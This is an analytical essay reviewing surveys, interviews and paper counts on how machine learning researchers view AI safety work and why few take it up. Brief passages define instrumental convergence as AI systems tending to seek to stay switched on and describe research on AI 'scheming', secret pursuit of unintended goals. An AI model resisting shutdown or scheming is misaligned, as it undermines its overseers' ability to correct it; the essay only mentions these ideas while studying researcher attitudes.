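In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, and 55% blamed people's concerns largely on misunderstanding. Many probably held both opinions. Different random groups answered the two questions, but if each group was typical of all respondents, at least 25% held both. The 55% is therefore weak evidence that researchers look down on safety research.

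Gates asked interviewees what they would want their colleagues to believe about AI if they could change their colleagues' perceptions. Forty-one people answered, some with more than one wish. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, 13 wanted them to have better opinions about advanced AI, and 13 said that AI was overhyped. Ten would have changed nothing. The analysts counted ethics and safety together, so the 18 may include people who cared about fairness but not alignment. The interviewees had also just spent much of an hour discussing risks, which may have influenced their answers. Still, people who considered the whole subject disreputable would be unlikely to want colleagues to care more about it.

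Complaints about hype are harder to interpret. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped may dismiss talk of superintelligent machines, but may also worry that hospitals will trust software that doesn't work.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Safety researchers often suspect that their critics haven't read the work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether this is true. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The mailing also went to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the survey. Two-thirds of participants were academics. The consent form mentioned AI safety, so people with strong feelings about the subject had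 more chance to self-select than in the ESPAI.

Participants rated how well they knew four terms from safety research:

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence, the idea behind Gates's shutdown argument, is that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Field writes in the abstract that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but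 in the detailed results that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

These gaps look less striking given that participants were also unfamiliar with some terms from their own field, ordinary machine learning. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training examples.

A person can also know an idea without knowing its name, as the neuroscientist in Gates's interviews did. Fifty-one per cent of Field's participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, though most participants barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". In Gates's interviews, 30 of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument had not heard of AI alignment.

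Participants who knew the safety terms were more worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. This weak correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The difference looks larger for the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

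Field thinks scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. On this view, a researcher who knows the shutdown problem only from films will dismiss it, but would take it more seriously after reading a careful account of it. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about safety, and they pick up the vocabulary as they read.

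Safety researchers make the relation look stronger, because they are both worried and well read. Only seven seem to have taken part, since every average that Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average score was 1.29 out of 5. If all seven were among the 20 to 26 people who knew scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the share who agreed from 15% to a little over 20%. That is still well below 41%, but with fewer than 20 people left, chance could explain the remaining gap.

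Field's survey included an experiment that might have distinguished between the two explanations. Each participant read one of four short texts, picked at random: an essay by Stuart Russell, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance, reading an argument should reduce it. Participants became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading may also be too little to change a view someone has held for years.

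Sceptics could also reverse Field's reasoning and argue that worry comes from ignorance of how AI systems work, since the most concerned participants knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the others. A correlation in one small survey cannot establish the cause either way.

Few participants rejected safety work altogether. Only 17% agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time, while 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% held both opinions. And 42% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists, was too far away to worry about. AI's progress since then has probably changed this answer the most.

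### What language researchers think of each other

A researcher may take safety seriously and still avoid it because of what colleagues might think. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) raise the general concern that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they believe the community doesn't value it. The team asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, to give their own opinions and to guess how many of their peers would agree.

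The 327 respondents made up about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who had published enough to qualify. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Respondents expected their peers to be divided on both statements, so they judged the field's opinions fairly well.

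Respondents were much worse at guessing their peers' views on other subjects. Only 17% believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but on average they guessed that 47% did. The survey found no similar gap on AGI, at least in the summer of 2022, though one would be expected if researchers privately cared about AGI while assuming that everyone else laughed at it. But Michael and colleagues asked about AGI as a subject, and people may judge a subject more kindly than the papers on it.

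In a survey of NLP researchers, 67% agreed that most published NLP research was of dubious scientific value, and respondents underestimated that share by 19 percentage points. A researcher who calls safety research dubious may therefore be applying a standard that most work in their own field also fails.

Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, the lowest share for any statement about AI's effects. Some commented that they would have accepted a less extreme comparison. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions, because people choose the data, the design and where to use the system. Both groups may have been worried about AI but rejected the statement because of its wording.

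### Which arguments researchers like

Gates and a collaborator studied the effect of presentation in a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They picked authors at random from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and about 28 of them rated eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

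A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ranked highest. Next were Gates's own talk about the 97 interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher, on why his colleagues should engage with safety. A talk by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked last. An essay by Ajeya Cotra, generally admired in the safety community, did little better. In their comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and more material from people who work in AI. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on fear or extinction, and wanted the material to be "realistic" rather than "speculative".

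The exact ranking is unreliable. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants all went through the material in the same order, and Carlsmith's talk came straight after Steinhardt's gentler posts, which may have made the talk seem more extreme. Gates's talk also had an advantage because participants knew Gates was running the study and had not yet paid them, although they seem to have criticised the talk freely.

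Even if the ranking were reliable, researchers might have liked Steinhardt's posts because of what they leave out. Readers of the study on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety researchers, soon noticed that the posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction. One reader suspected that researchers "like AGI Safety arguments that don't really cover AGI Safety concerns". If so, researchers objected to the content of the other texts and not just to their style. The study also didn't measure whether any text changed researchers' minds, so a high score shows only that they liked it.

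Another reader pointed out that status might explain the results, since participants could see who had written what. A claim that seems speculative from a stranger may seem deep from a famous professor. The reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. If Cotra's essay did much better under the name of a well-known machine learning researcher, that would show that scepticism depended partly on the author's name. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but doubted that they would have the time and money to test it.

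### A hundred conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety, mostly with other doctoral students. He describes them in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022). Some of the conversations took place in front of a poster titled "AI safety introduction - questions welcome" at two gatherings of European students. Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected. They asked him to clarify the problem or asked how they could contribute.

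People were less likely to take him seriously when he began by talking about human extinction, and he thinks they suspected him of seeking attention. They were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing why a model gives a particular answer. He also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended not to take a blog post seriously, but would take a paper seriously even before peer review.

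Hobbhahn's poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes". When a reader pointed this out, he replied that many of his conversations did get to the subject of extinction, but usually after about half an hour on other things. If he had opened with extinction, he might have lost many of the people who were willing to discuss it later.

Hobbhahn found professors and postdocs the most dismissive. He suggests this was because their status depends on their current field, they outranked the student talking to them, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. But he spoke to only a handful of professors, and the larger studies give little evidence that concern falls steeply with seniority. Senior ESPAI respondents were only slightly less worried than others, and the people who accepted Gates's arguments had a higher average h-index than those who didn't.

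Some of the scepticism Hobbhahn met was about other topics, because people often took "AI safety" to mean fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. A careful technical introduction can make this confusion worse if it leaves out why safety researchers care about the problem. Hendrycks had to decide how much of that reasoning to include in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper he wrote with three colleagues for an academic audience. He later explained that many academic readers would not have been open to a full treatment of existential risk. Hobbhahn found the paper especially useful to send to academics. It may have won safety research some respect, but readers could respect work on robustness without having considered the argument about extinction.

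Researchers who came to respect safety work rarely changed what they worked on, even when they agreed that safety was a very big problem and knew they could contribute. Many preferred to describe their existing research as safety research, which Hobbhahn admits he had done himself.

### Distrust of how the field works

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer in 2025 that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Many students had since taken up the subject, but other researchers still complained about how safety researchers work.

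One complaint is that safety researchers publish too much on their own forums and too little where outsiders would check their work. Some NLP researchers say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal parts produce its answers, ignore earlier papers and reinvent existing methods. Researchers who have spent years on those methods will find this irritating and may conclude that the newcomers aren't serious. Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual venues: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

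Speed is a better excuse for avoiding peer review. Hobbhahn, who by then ran the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time when new models appear so often. Peer review in machine learning is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers have used ChatGPT to do their reviews. Safety researchers may therefore lose less quality control by avoiding peer review than biologists would, but they still lose the approval that other academics recognise.

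A more serious criticism concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. One group of researchers compared this work with that of scientists who claimed about fifty years ago to have taught apes language. They argued that in both cases a small, close-knit group wanted to find something and was too quick to see it in ambiguous behaviour. These critics took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments. Their criticism is a reason to do safety research more carefully, and it might attract a sceptical experimenter who thinks they could do better.

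### Experience against survey answers

Hendrycks and a co-author gave a much bleaker account of the field's attitude in a 2022 essay on how machine learning research works, part of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wrote that safety and value alignment were "generally toxic words", although safety was gaining respect through its links with robustness and reliability. Researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They partly blamed safety researchers for producing few good papers and a lot of complaints. Hendrycks had counted the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and found that only about 2% were related to safety.

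The essay's account of researchers' attitudes came mainly from Hendrycks's own experience. According to the essay, nobody had surveyed experts' views on safety for a while, though Zhang's team had found 68% in favour of giving safety more priority in 2019. A reader replied with results from the 2016 ESPAI, which seemed to contradict the essay, and asked whether a new survey would come out differently or whether respondents had just been agreeable.

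One of the essay's two authors replied that surveys don't always convey how people feel about a research area or the people working in it. Respondents might accept that Russell's argument points at an important problem without thinking anyone should work on it now, and more than 60% had rated the problem less valuable to work on than others. The survey was also six years old, and Hendrycks's experience was more recent.

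AI Impacts ran a new survey within months, and the results supported the reader's view. Respondents were much more in favour of giving safety higher priority than those in 2016, and far fewer thought Russell's problem was less valuable to work on than other problems. Hendrycks's experience was a poor guide to how most respondents would answer those questions. He knew a particular part of the field, and people tend to remember scorn better than polite approval.

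But the reply was right that the ESPAI doesn't measure regard for safety researchers. A respondent could want society to give safety research much more priority because they think the existing work is poor. Surveys also record what people say in private, while Hendrycks was describing what he had heard around him. For a student choosing a thesis topic, the attitudes researchers express publicly may matter more. A paper usually has only a few reviewers, and one who thinks alignment is science fiction can greatly hurt its chances of acceptance even if most of the field disagrees. One could measure this effect by sending reviewers the same paper with and without the word "alignment" in its title and comparing their scores.

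## What leads researchers to take up safety work?

Few surveys have asked researchers why they took up safety work. Most of the evidence describes what these researchers are like or how many papers they publish, so their reasons have to be pieced together from that and from a few personal accounts.

### People who made the move

About 125 alignment researchers filled in a questionnaire for AE Studio, a software company that also works on alignment (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Nearly all found it through a LessWrong post that advertised a $40 donation to charity for each eligible respondent. The questionnaire covered personality, moral values and opinions about the field, but the published results don't cover why respondents entered the field.

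Berg and colleagues suggest that neuroticism, a tendency to feel negative emotions strongly, may be part of what interests alignment researchers in AI safety, because these researchers scored higher on it than the general population in a personality test. But explaining why one machine learning researcher takes up alignment and another doesn't would require scores from other machine learning researchers, who may score just as high. The respondents had also already entered the field when they took the test, and thinking about catastrophes all day might have raised their scores.

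Respondents generally did not think that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived. In early 2024, most of them did not expect AGI within five years. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews wanted evidence that the danger was only a few years off before changing priorities, but the respondents had started safety work without expecting it so soon and without much confidence that the field would succeed.

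The alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues were most enthusiastic about evaluating models and interpretability. Berg and colleagues suspect that this is because progress in those areas is tangible, measurable and prestigious. If so, the usual academic motives still influence people who entered the field out of concern. In written comments, respondents also described the typical alignment researcher as altruistic, good at mathematics and driven by interest in the work. This is some evidence that intellectual interest is a motive, though people tend to describe their own group generously.

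A few people have asked the question directly. In a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone involved in Alignment Jam, a series of research events, mentioned a survey of 70 people that was "basically, 'what converted you'", and offered to share the results privately. One newcomer used the chat group of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to look for people who had known machine learning before they came to safety, and three suitable people answered. The newcomer said all three had been deeply influenced by *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone the newcomer had contacted then objected that they themselves hadn't mentioned the book.

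Even a reliable count of this kind would be hard to interpret. Suppose 30 out of 40 safety researchers named *Superintelligence*. To know whether the book had much effect, we would also need to know how many people read it and continued with other work, such as computer vision, but nobody asks them.

The three people in Gates's interviews who already worked on alignment were all academics who accepted both arguments about risk and expected advanced AI within 50 years. This fits the idea that concern about risk leads people to work on safety, but they could have become more convinced after they started.

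People rarely mention mentors or jobs in these accounts, although those hoping to enter the field put both near the top of what they lacked. The way the question was asked may explain this, because someone asked what convinced them will probably name a book or an argument and leave out the supervisor who had an opening. Even if an argument led someone to look for safety work, a supervisor or a salary could be why they are still doing it five years later.

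### A resignation in the newspapers

The press interviews researchers who are worried about AI mostly when they quit. Jacob Coxon spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned publicly in September 2026. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Coxon accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to a report in the Greek newspaper To Vima, he was quitting the AI industry because he did not want to take part in that race. He said many colleagues now used words such as "crunchtime" and "endgame".

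These are news stories about one 27-year-old, and a public resignation is far more likely to make the news than a quiet transfer to a safety team. But his case shows that strong concern does not always lead to safety research. A worried researcher can also leave the industry, campaign for regulation, or stay in the same job hoping to be a good influence there, and a count of safety researchers would miss all of these people.

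### Who is more sympathetic?

Larger surveys can at least show which researchers are more open to the case for safety work. In *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, Ash Jafari reanalysed the public data from the 2022 ESPAI. Researchers with five or fewer years of experience thought advanced AI was riskier than more experienced researchers did. Respondents who had thought more about advanced AI or its effects on society were more in favour of giving safety research higher priority, and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Respondents with a first degree from North America were more worried than those with one from Europe or Asia.

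There are several possible reasons why more experienced researchers are less worried. People who entered the field recently may have heard about safety as students. Long experience may make researchers better judges of what AI can do, or more attached to the work they have built a career on. Or worried people may leave after a few years, as Coxon did, so that the senior researchers who remain are calmer. A survey that questions everyone only once can't distinguish between these explanations. The link between thinking about AI and worrying about it is similarly hard to interpret, since people who are worried have a reason to think about it.

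Some of Jafari's other comparisons look like noise. Academics were more concerned than people in industry about AI advances causing human extinction or a similar loss of power, but less concerned about humans losing control of AI and that causing the same outcome. The second is one way for the first to happen, so the reversal is odd. It is possible, since different random groups of respondents may have answered the two questions, but it is also what one would expect from chance.

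Jafari's graphs have error bars of one standard error, which make differences look more certain than they are. If two bars are equally long and almost touch, a difference between the groups at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time if there were no real difference, compared with the usual threshold of 5%.

### Why patterns from a large table mislead

Gates spent more than 40 hours trying to work out from the 2022 interviews which researchers would be interested in alignment, but found only weak patterns. Interest in alignment work did not vary with age or h-index, and academics were only a little more interested than people in industry. Researchers who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger, which is the opposite of what Jafari found in the larger survey.

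The comparison by research field shows that such patterns can be fragile. People in natural language processing were the most interested in alignment when the analysts used field labels from web pages, but people in systems and computing stood out when they used labels from the interviews. The natural language processing group had six people with usable answers, and the systems and computing group had four.

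The number of correlations tested matters as much as the size of the groups. Analysts usually call a correlation significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if the two things were unrelated. In one table, the analysts tested 372 correlations between 31 characteristics of the interviewees, such as country and field, and 12 of their answers. They found 17 with p-values below 0.05, but about 19 would be expected even if none of the 372 relations were real.

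With the field labels from the web pages, the table had 360 correlations. By chance, 18 would be expected to have p-values below 0.05, and 26 did. Some of those 26 may well be real, but the count alone isn't enough to identify them.

The strongest correlation in the first table was the one between accepting both arguments about risk and being at a higher-ranked university, with a p-value of 0.0018. Taken alone, that looks convincing. But the chance that at least one of 372 unrelated pairs would do as well is

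1 − (1 − 0.0018)^372 ≈ 0.49.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because this calculation treats the correlations as independent when several of the answers measure nearly the same thing. Still, a result this striking somewhere in the table would not be very surprising even if university rank were unrelated to respondents' opinions.

The remedy is to choose one pattern in advance and test for it in new data. The idea that newer researchers are more worried has passed a weak test of this kind, because the 2023 ESPAI also found less concern among people with at least twenty years in their field. Nobody seems to have run a similar test for university rank.

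### Does a conversation change what people do?

Gates had hoped that the interviews would interest people in safety. On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed the 86 interviewees from the second project to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

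Both figures are high for a single conversation of about an hour, held five to six months earlier. Politeness may have raised them slightly, since people were replying to a friendly interviewer who had paid them and was now writing to them personally. There was no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed.

None of the people who had been interested in alignment work reported taking a new action. The table sorts the replies by what people had said in the interview.

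| Answer about working on alignment | Replied about new actions | Reported a new action |
|---|---|---|
| No | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Interested under certain conditions | 11 | 0 |
| Already working on it | 2 | 0 |
| No usable answer | 41 | 5 (12%) |
| All | 82 | 12 (15%) |

It looks as if the people who refused were the ones who acted. To see how easily chance could produce this, take the 39 people in the first two rows, of whom 7 reported a new action. If those 7 were scattered at random among the 39, the probability that none of them would be among the 11 interested people is

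(28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33) ≈ 0.077.

This one-sided exact test counts only results where the interested people did unusually little. Before seeing the data, almost anyone would have expected them to do more than the others, so equally unlikely results in that direction should count too. Including them raises the probability to about 0.16. The replies are therefore poor evidence that interested people act less than those who refuse. With no positive answers out of 11, the true share of positive answers among similar people could be anything from zero to a little over a quarter.

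The replies count against treating "I'm interested" as a good sign that someone will act. If half of the people who said this later acted, the chance of all 11 answering "no" would be about one in 2,000.

Gates did not know exactly what people counted as a new action. Some who answered "no" added comments about projects or decisions at work, so they seem to have had something fairly substantial in mind. Others may have counted reading a paper on alignment or raising the subject with a colleague, which a researcher can do even after declining to work on alignment. An interested person who took "new action" to mean a new research project might have answered "no" because they needed more than six months to find a question and a collaborator.

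Two other details suggest that many of the actions were small, or had little to do with alignment research. Almost all of the 12 people who took action had never heard of AI alignment before the interview. The published correlation for computational neuroscience and biology also implies that 4 of the 7 people in that area who replied had taken action, compared with 8 of the other 75. This is one of the patterns from the large tables, so it may be a coincidence. If it is real, it is surprising, because the neuroscientist whose transcript Gates published did not think the field contributed much to the problem.

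Reports of a lasting effect on beliefs were only weakly related to action. Of the 47 people who accepted the alignment argument, 9 reported a new action, compared with 2 of the 33 who did not. Yet those who had not accepted it were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs. They may have found the conversation interesting without being persuaded, or they may have been persuaded later.

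### An evening at Harvard

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), analysed the answers of 89 people who filled in the same questionnaire immediately before and after an event at Harvard on the evening of 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and put counterarguments to him, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

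Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody did much to hold the companies back. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The median rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%, and the mean from about 51% to 57%.

People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard "a little" about it beforehand raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered theirs and none raised it. Similarly, almost everybody in Gates's follow-up who reported a new action had been new to alignment. However, Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone just impressed by a new argument might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

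The study provides little evidence about machine learning researchers. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject, and people who go to hear a talk with that title are unusual to begin with. Their median estimate before Soares spoke was about 50%, compared with 5% among ESPAI respondents in 2023. Forty people filled in only the first questionnaire, and some may have left because they disliked what they heard. Soares, whose effect the study measured, was also one of its two authors.

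Kestin and Soares measured Harvard attendees' opinions within a single evening and did not ask about their behavior. Gates asked interviewees about both months later. About half reported a lasting change in belief, but only about one in seven had done anything new. If the Harvard attendees were similar, most of those who raised their estimate would have continued their usual work.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a small poll that showed such arguments to members of the American public. The results were so confusing that the team ran four versions of the poll.

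### How much safety research gets published?

Published papers are evidence of what researchers do, independent of what they say in surveys. Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences for *Whose Safety?* and used language models to sort them by subject. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three natural language processing, and three AI ethics.

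| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control or catastrophe, and if safety was at least as important as the paper's other goals. They chose this narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks require action. It excludes robustness and explanation methods for narrower systems. They classed most work on privacy and social bias as ethics.

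The total depends on how safety work is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), by Roytburg and Miller, traces the field's technical agenda to five problems, including keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in its training, so their classification of papers includes robustness. It also includes explainability. Hendrycks counted about 2% by hand for NeurIPS 2021, compared with 0.7% in the table, possibly because he used a broader definition.

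The ESPAI definition is also broader, since it includes any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and one version of its examples mentioned bias. Adding the 1,213 ethics papers from 2025 to the safety papers gives 12.4% of the total, and including robustness research would raise that share further. Comparing the 70% of respondents who wanted more priority for "safety research" with a narrow count of safety papers therefore uses the term in two senses.

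The language models sorted the papers accurately enough to show the trend, but not perfectly. Silva and Oduro had a second model repeat part of the work, and the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count. Where they disagreed on this, a human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. Errors of this size might change the 6.4% figure somewhat, but they could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise.

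The papers' topics offer some clues about motives. About 35% of the safety papers were on interpretability, 19% on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18% on alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Silva and Oduro, who criticise the field for neglecting harm to Black people, also found that 37% of safety abstracts described no harm. This may be because abstracts are short or because researchers take the danger for granted. But researchers can also study how a language model works out of curiosity, and companies have commercial reasons to want chatbots that follow instructions and resist attack.

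The timing suggests that researchers took up safety work because of opportunity as well as conviction. The share of researchers who wanted more priority for safety was about the same in 2019, 2022 and 2023, while the share of safety papers tripled between 2020 and 2023 and then more than quadrupled in two years. By then researchers could experiment on capable language models, which met the demand for examples in existing systems. Students were asking for supervisors in the subject, and it had become fashionable. The comparison is loose, since survey respondents judged priority relative to its current level, and opinion may have moved after 2023. Still, safety research evidently could grow greatly without a large increase beforehand in the number of people who said they favoured it.

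### A small share is not proof of hypocrisy

The share of papers about safety can't show that researchers call for safety research and then don't do it, even if safety is defined consistently, because it measures papers rather than people. The 6.4% could come from one researcher in sixteen working only on safety, or from every researcher devoting one paper in sixteen to it.

Silva and Oduro's count also leaves out some safety research. It covers only papers in the conferences' main programmes, not their workshops, and many safety researchers publish on their own forums. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) points out that companies sometimes have good reasons not to publish safety methods that could also make AI systems more useful.

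Respondents who ticked "more" may still have wanted safety to be a small part of the field. In 2023, safety made up 1.5% of papers, so someone who wanted it to double could have been content with 3%. By 2025 the share had passed 6%, so that person could have seen the increase they wanted without moving into safety research themselves.

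## How far do stated reasons explain what researchers do?

Paper counts show that safety research has grown, but almost everything we know about individual researchers' motives comes from what they say about themselves. Their answers are probably a fair guide to obstacles they can see, such as a grant that covers only one topic, but they are a worse guide to influences that people don't notice or would rather not admit.

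### What "not my area" can mean

In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take its survey a link where they could say why, and twelve did. Katja Grace points out in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that "don't have time" is hard to interpret, because someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

Gates often heard interviewees say that alignment was not their problem, and that answer is just as ambiguous. Three researchers might all say "it's not my area" for different reasons. Anil thinks that talk of misaligned machines is nonsense, but he likes the interviewer and doesn't want an argument. Beth accepts the case for concern and would switch if she didn't need two more papers to get a job. Carlos has worked on speech recognition for eight years and has never considered anything else. An analyst would give all three answers the same tag. Yet a better argument might persuade Anil,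 Beth might switch if a safety project were likely to give her a publication, and Carlos might only need a colleague to suggest a joint project.

Anil is being tactful, but Carlos may not know why he has stayed where he is. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one of their own experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

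Nisbett and Wilson's explanation is that people asked for a reason pick a plausible cause rather than recall how they decided. Their answer will be right if the real cause was easy to notice and is the kind of thing people expect to matter. By this rule, Marta, the hypothetical student whose salary comes from a crop disease grant, is probably right that the grant keeps her in computer vision. She is less likely to notice the effect of sitting among people who never mention safety.

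Researchers may also leave alignment alone partly because thousands of other people could work on it, without realising how much this affects them. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson also describe, participants who overheard what sounded like a seizure in the next room were less likely to help when more people could hear it, yet they insisted that the presence of others had made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because researchers have years to think about what they work on, whereas an emergency is over in minutes.

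Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they conceded that some participants might have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues found more accurate self-reports in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). They asked people to choose 100 times between two homes to rent, which varied at random in nine ways, such as size and traffic noise. They estimated from the choices how much weight each person gave each feature, then compared this with what the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. For choices between films it was 0.57. Decision scientists had predicted only 0.44 for the homes.

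People also described the weight they gave each factor more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they weren't just guessing from their own behaviour. They were worse at describing how they had combined the weights into a decision. Only about a third of those choosing homes got that completely right.

These results show that people sometimes know their own reasons, but the participants' task was much easier than explaining a career. They saw the features in a table, knew that they should pay attention to how they chose, and answered soon afterwards. A researcher usually chooses a field once or twice, perhaps because a supervisor had an opening, and explains the choice years later. Gates asked some of the early interviewees how they had come to their current topic, but dropped the question after 22 people had answered it. More answers would have provided a useful comparison,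 because the reasons for taking up one subject may be more informative than the reasons for refusing another.

### A probability or a worry

Even people who know their own minds give different answers to different questions. In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in the London survey the following summer, only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk.

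The London team invited people who had written at least one of 43,325 AI papers that had appeared online since 2020. They included social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, so the sample was broader than ESPAI's. The team analysed replies from about 4% of the people it invited. Differences between the samples may explain some of the gap, but the questions were so different that a large gap would be likely even if the same people had answered both surveys.

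A researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe may still worry most about mass unemployment, because it seems nearly certain and could affect their own children. This researcher would correctly count as taking extinction seriously in ESPAI and as most worried about jobs in the London survey.

Open questions also give lower figures for any particular answer, because people have to think of it themselves. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, 58% picked the economy when it was on a list of five issues, but only 35% named it without a list. A list could make a bigger difference for the dangers of AI, which many researchers seldom discuss, than it did for the economy during a financial crisis.

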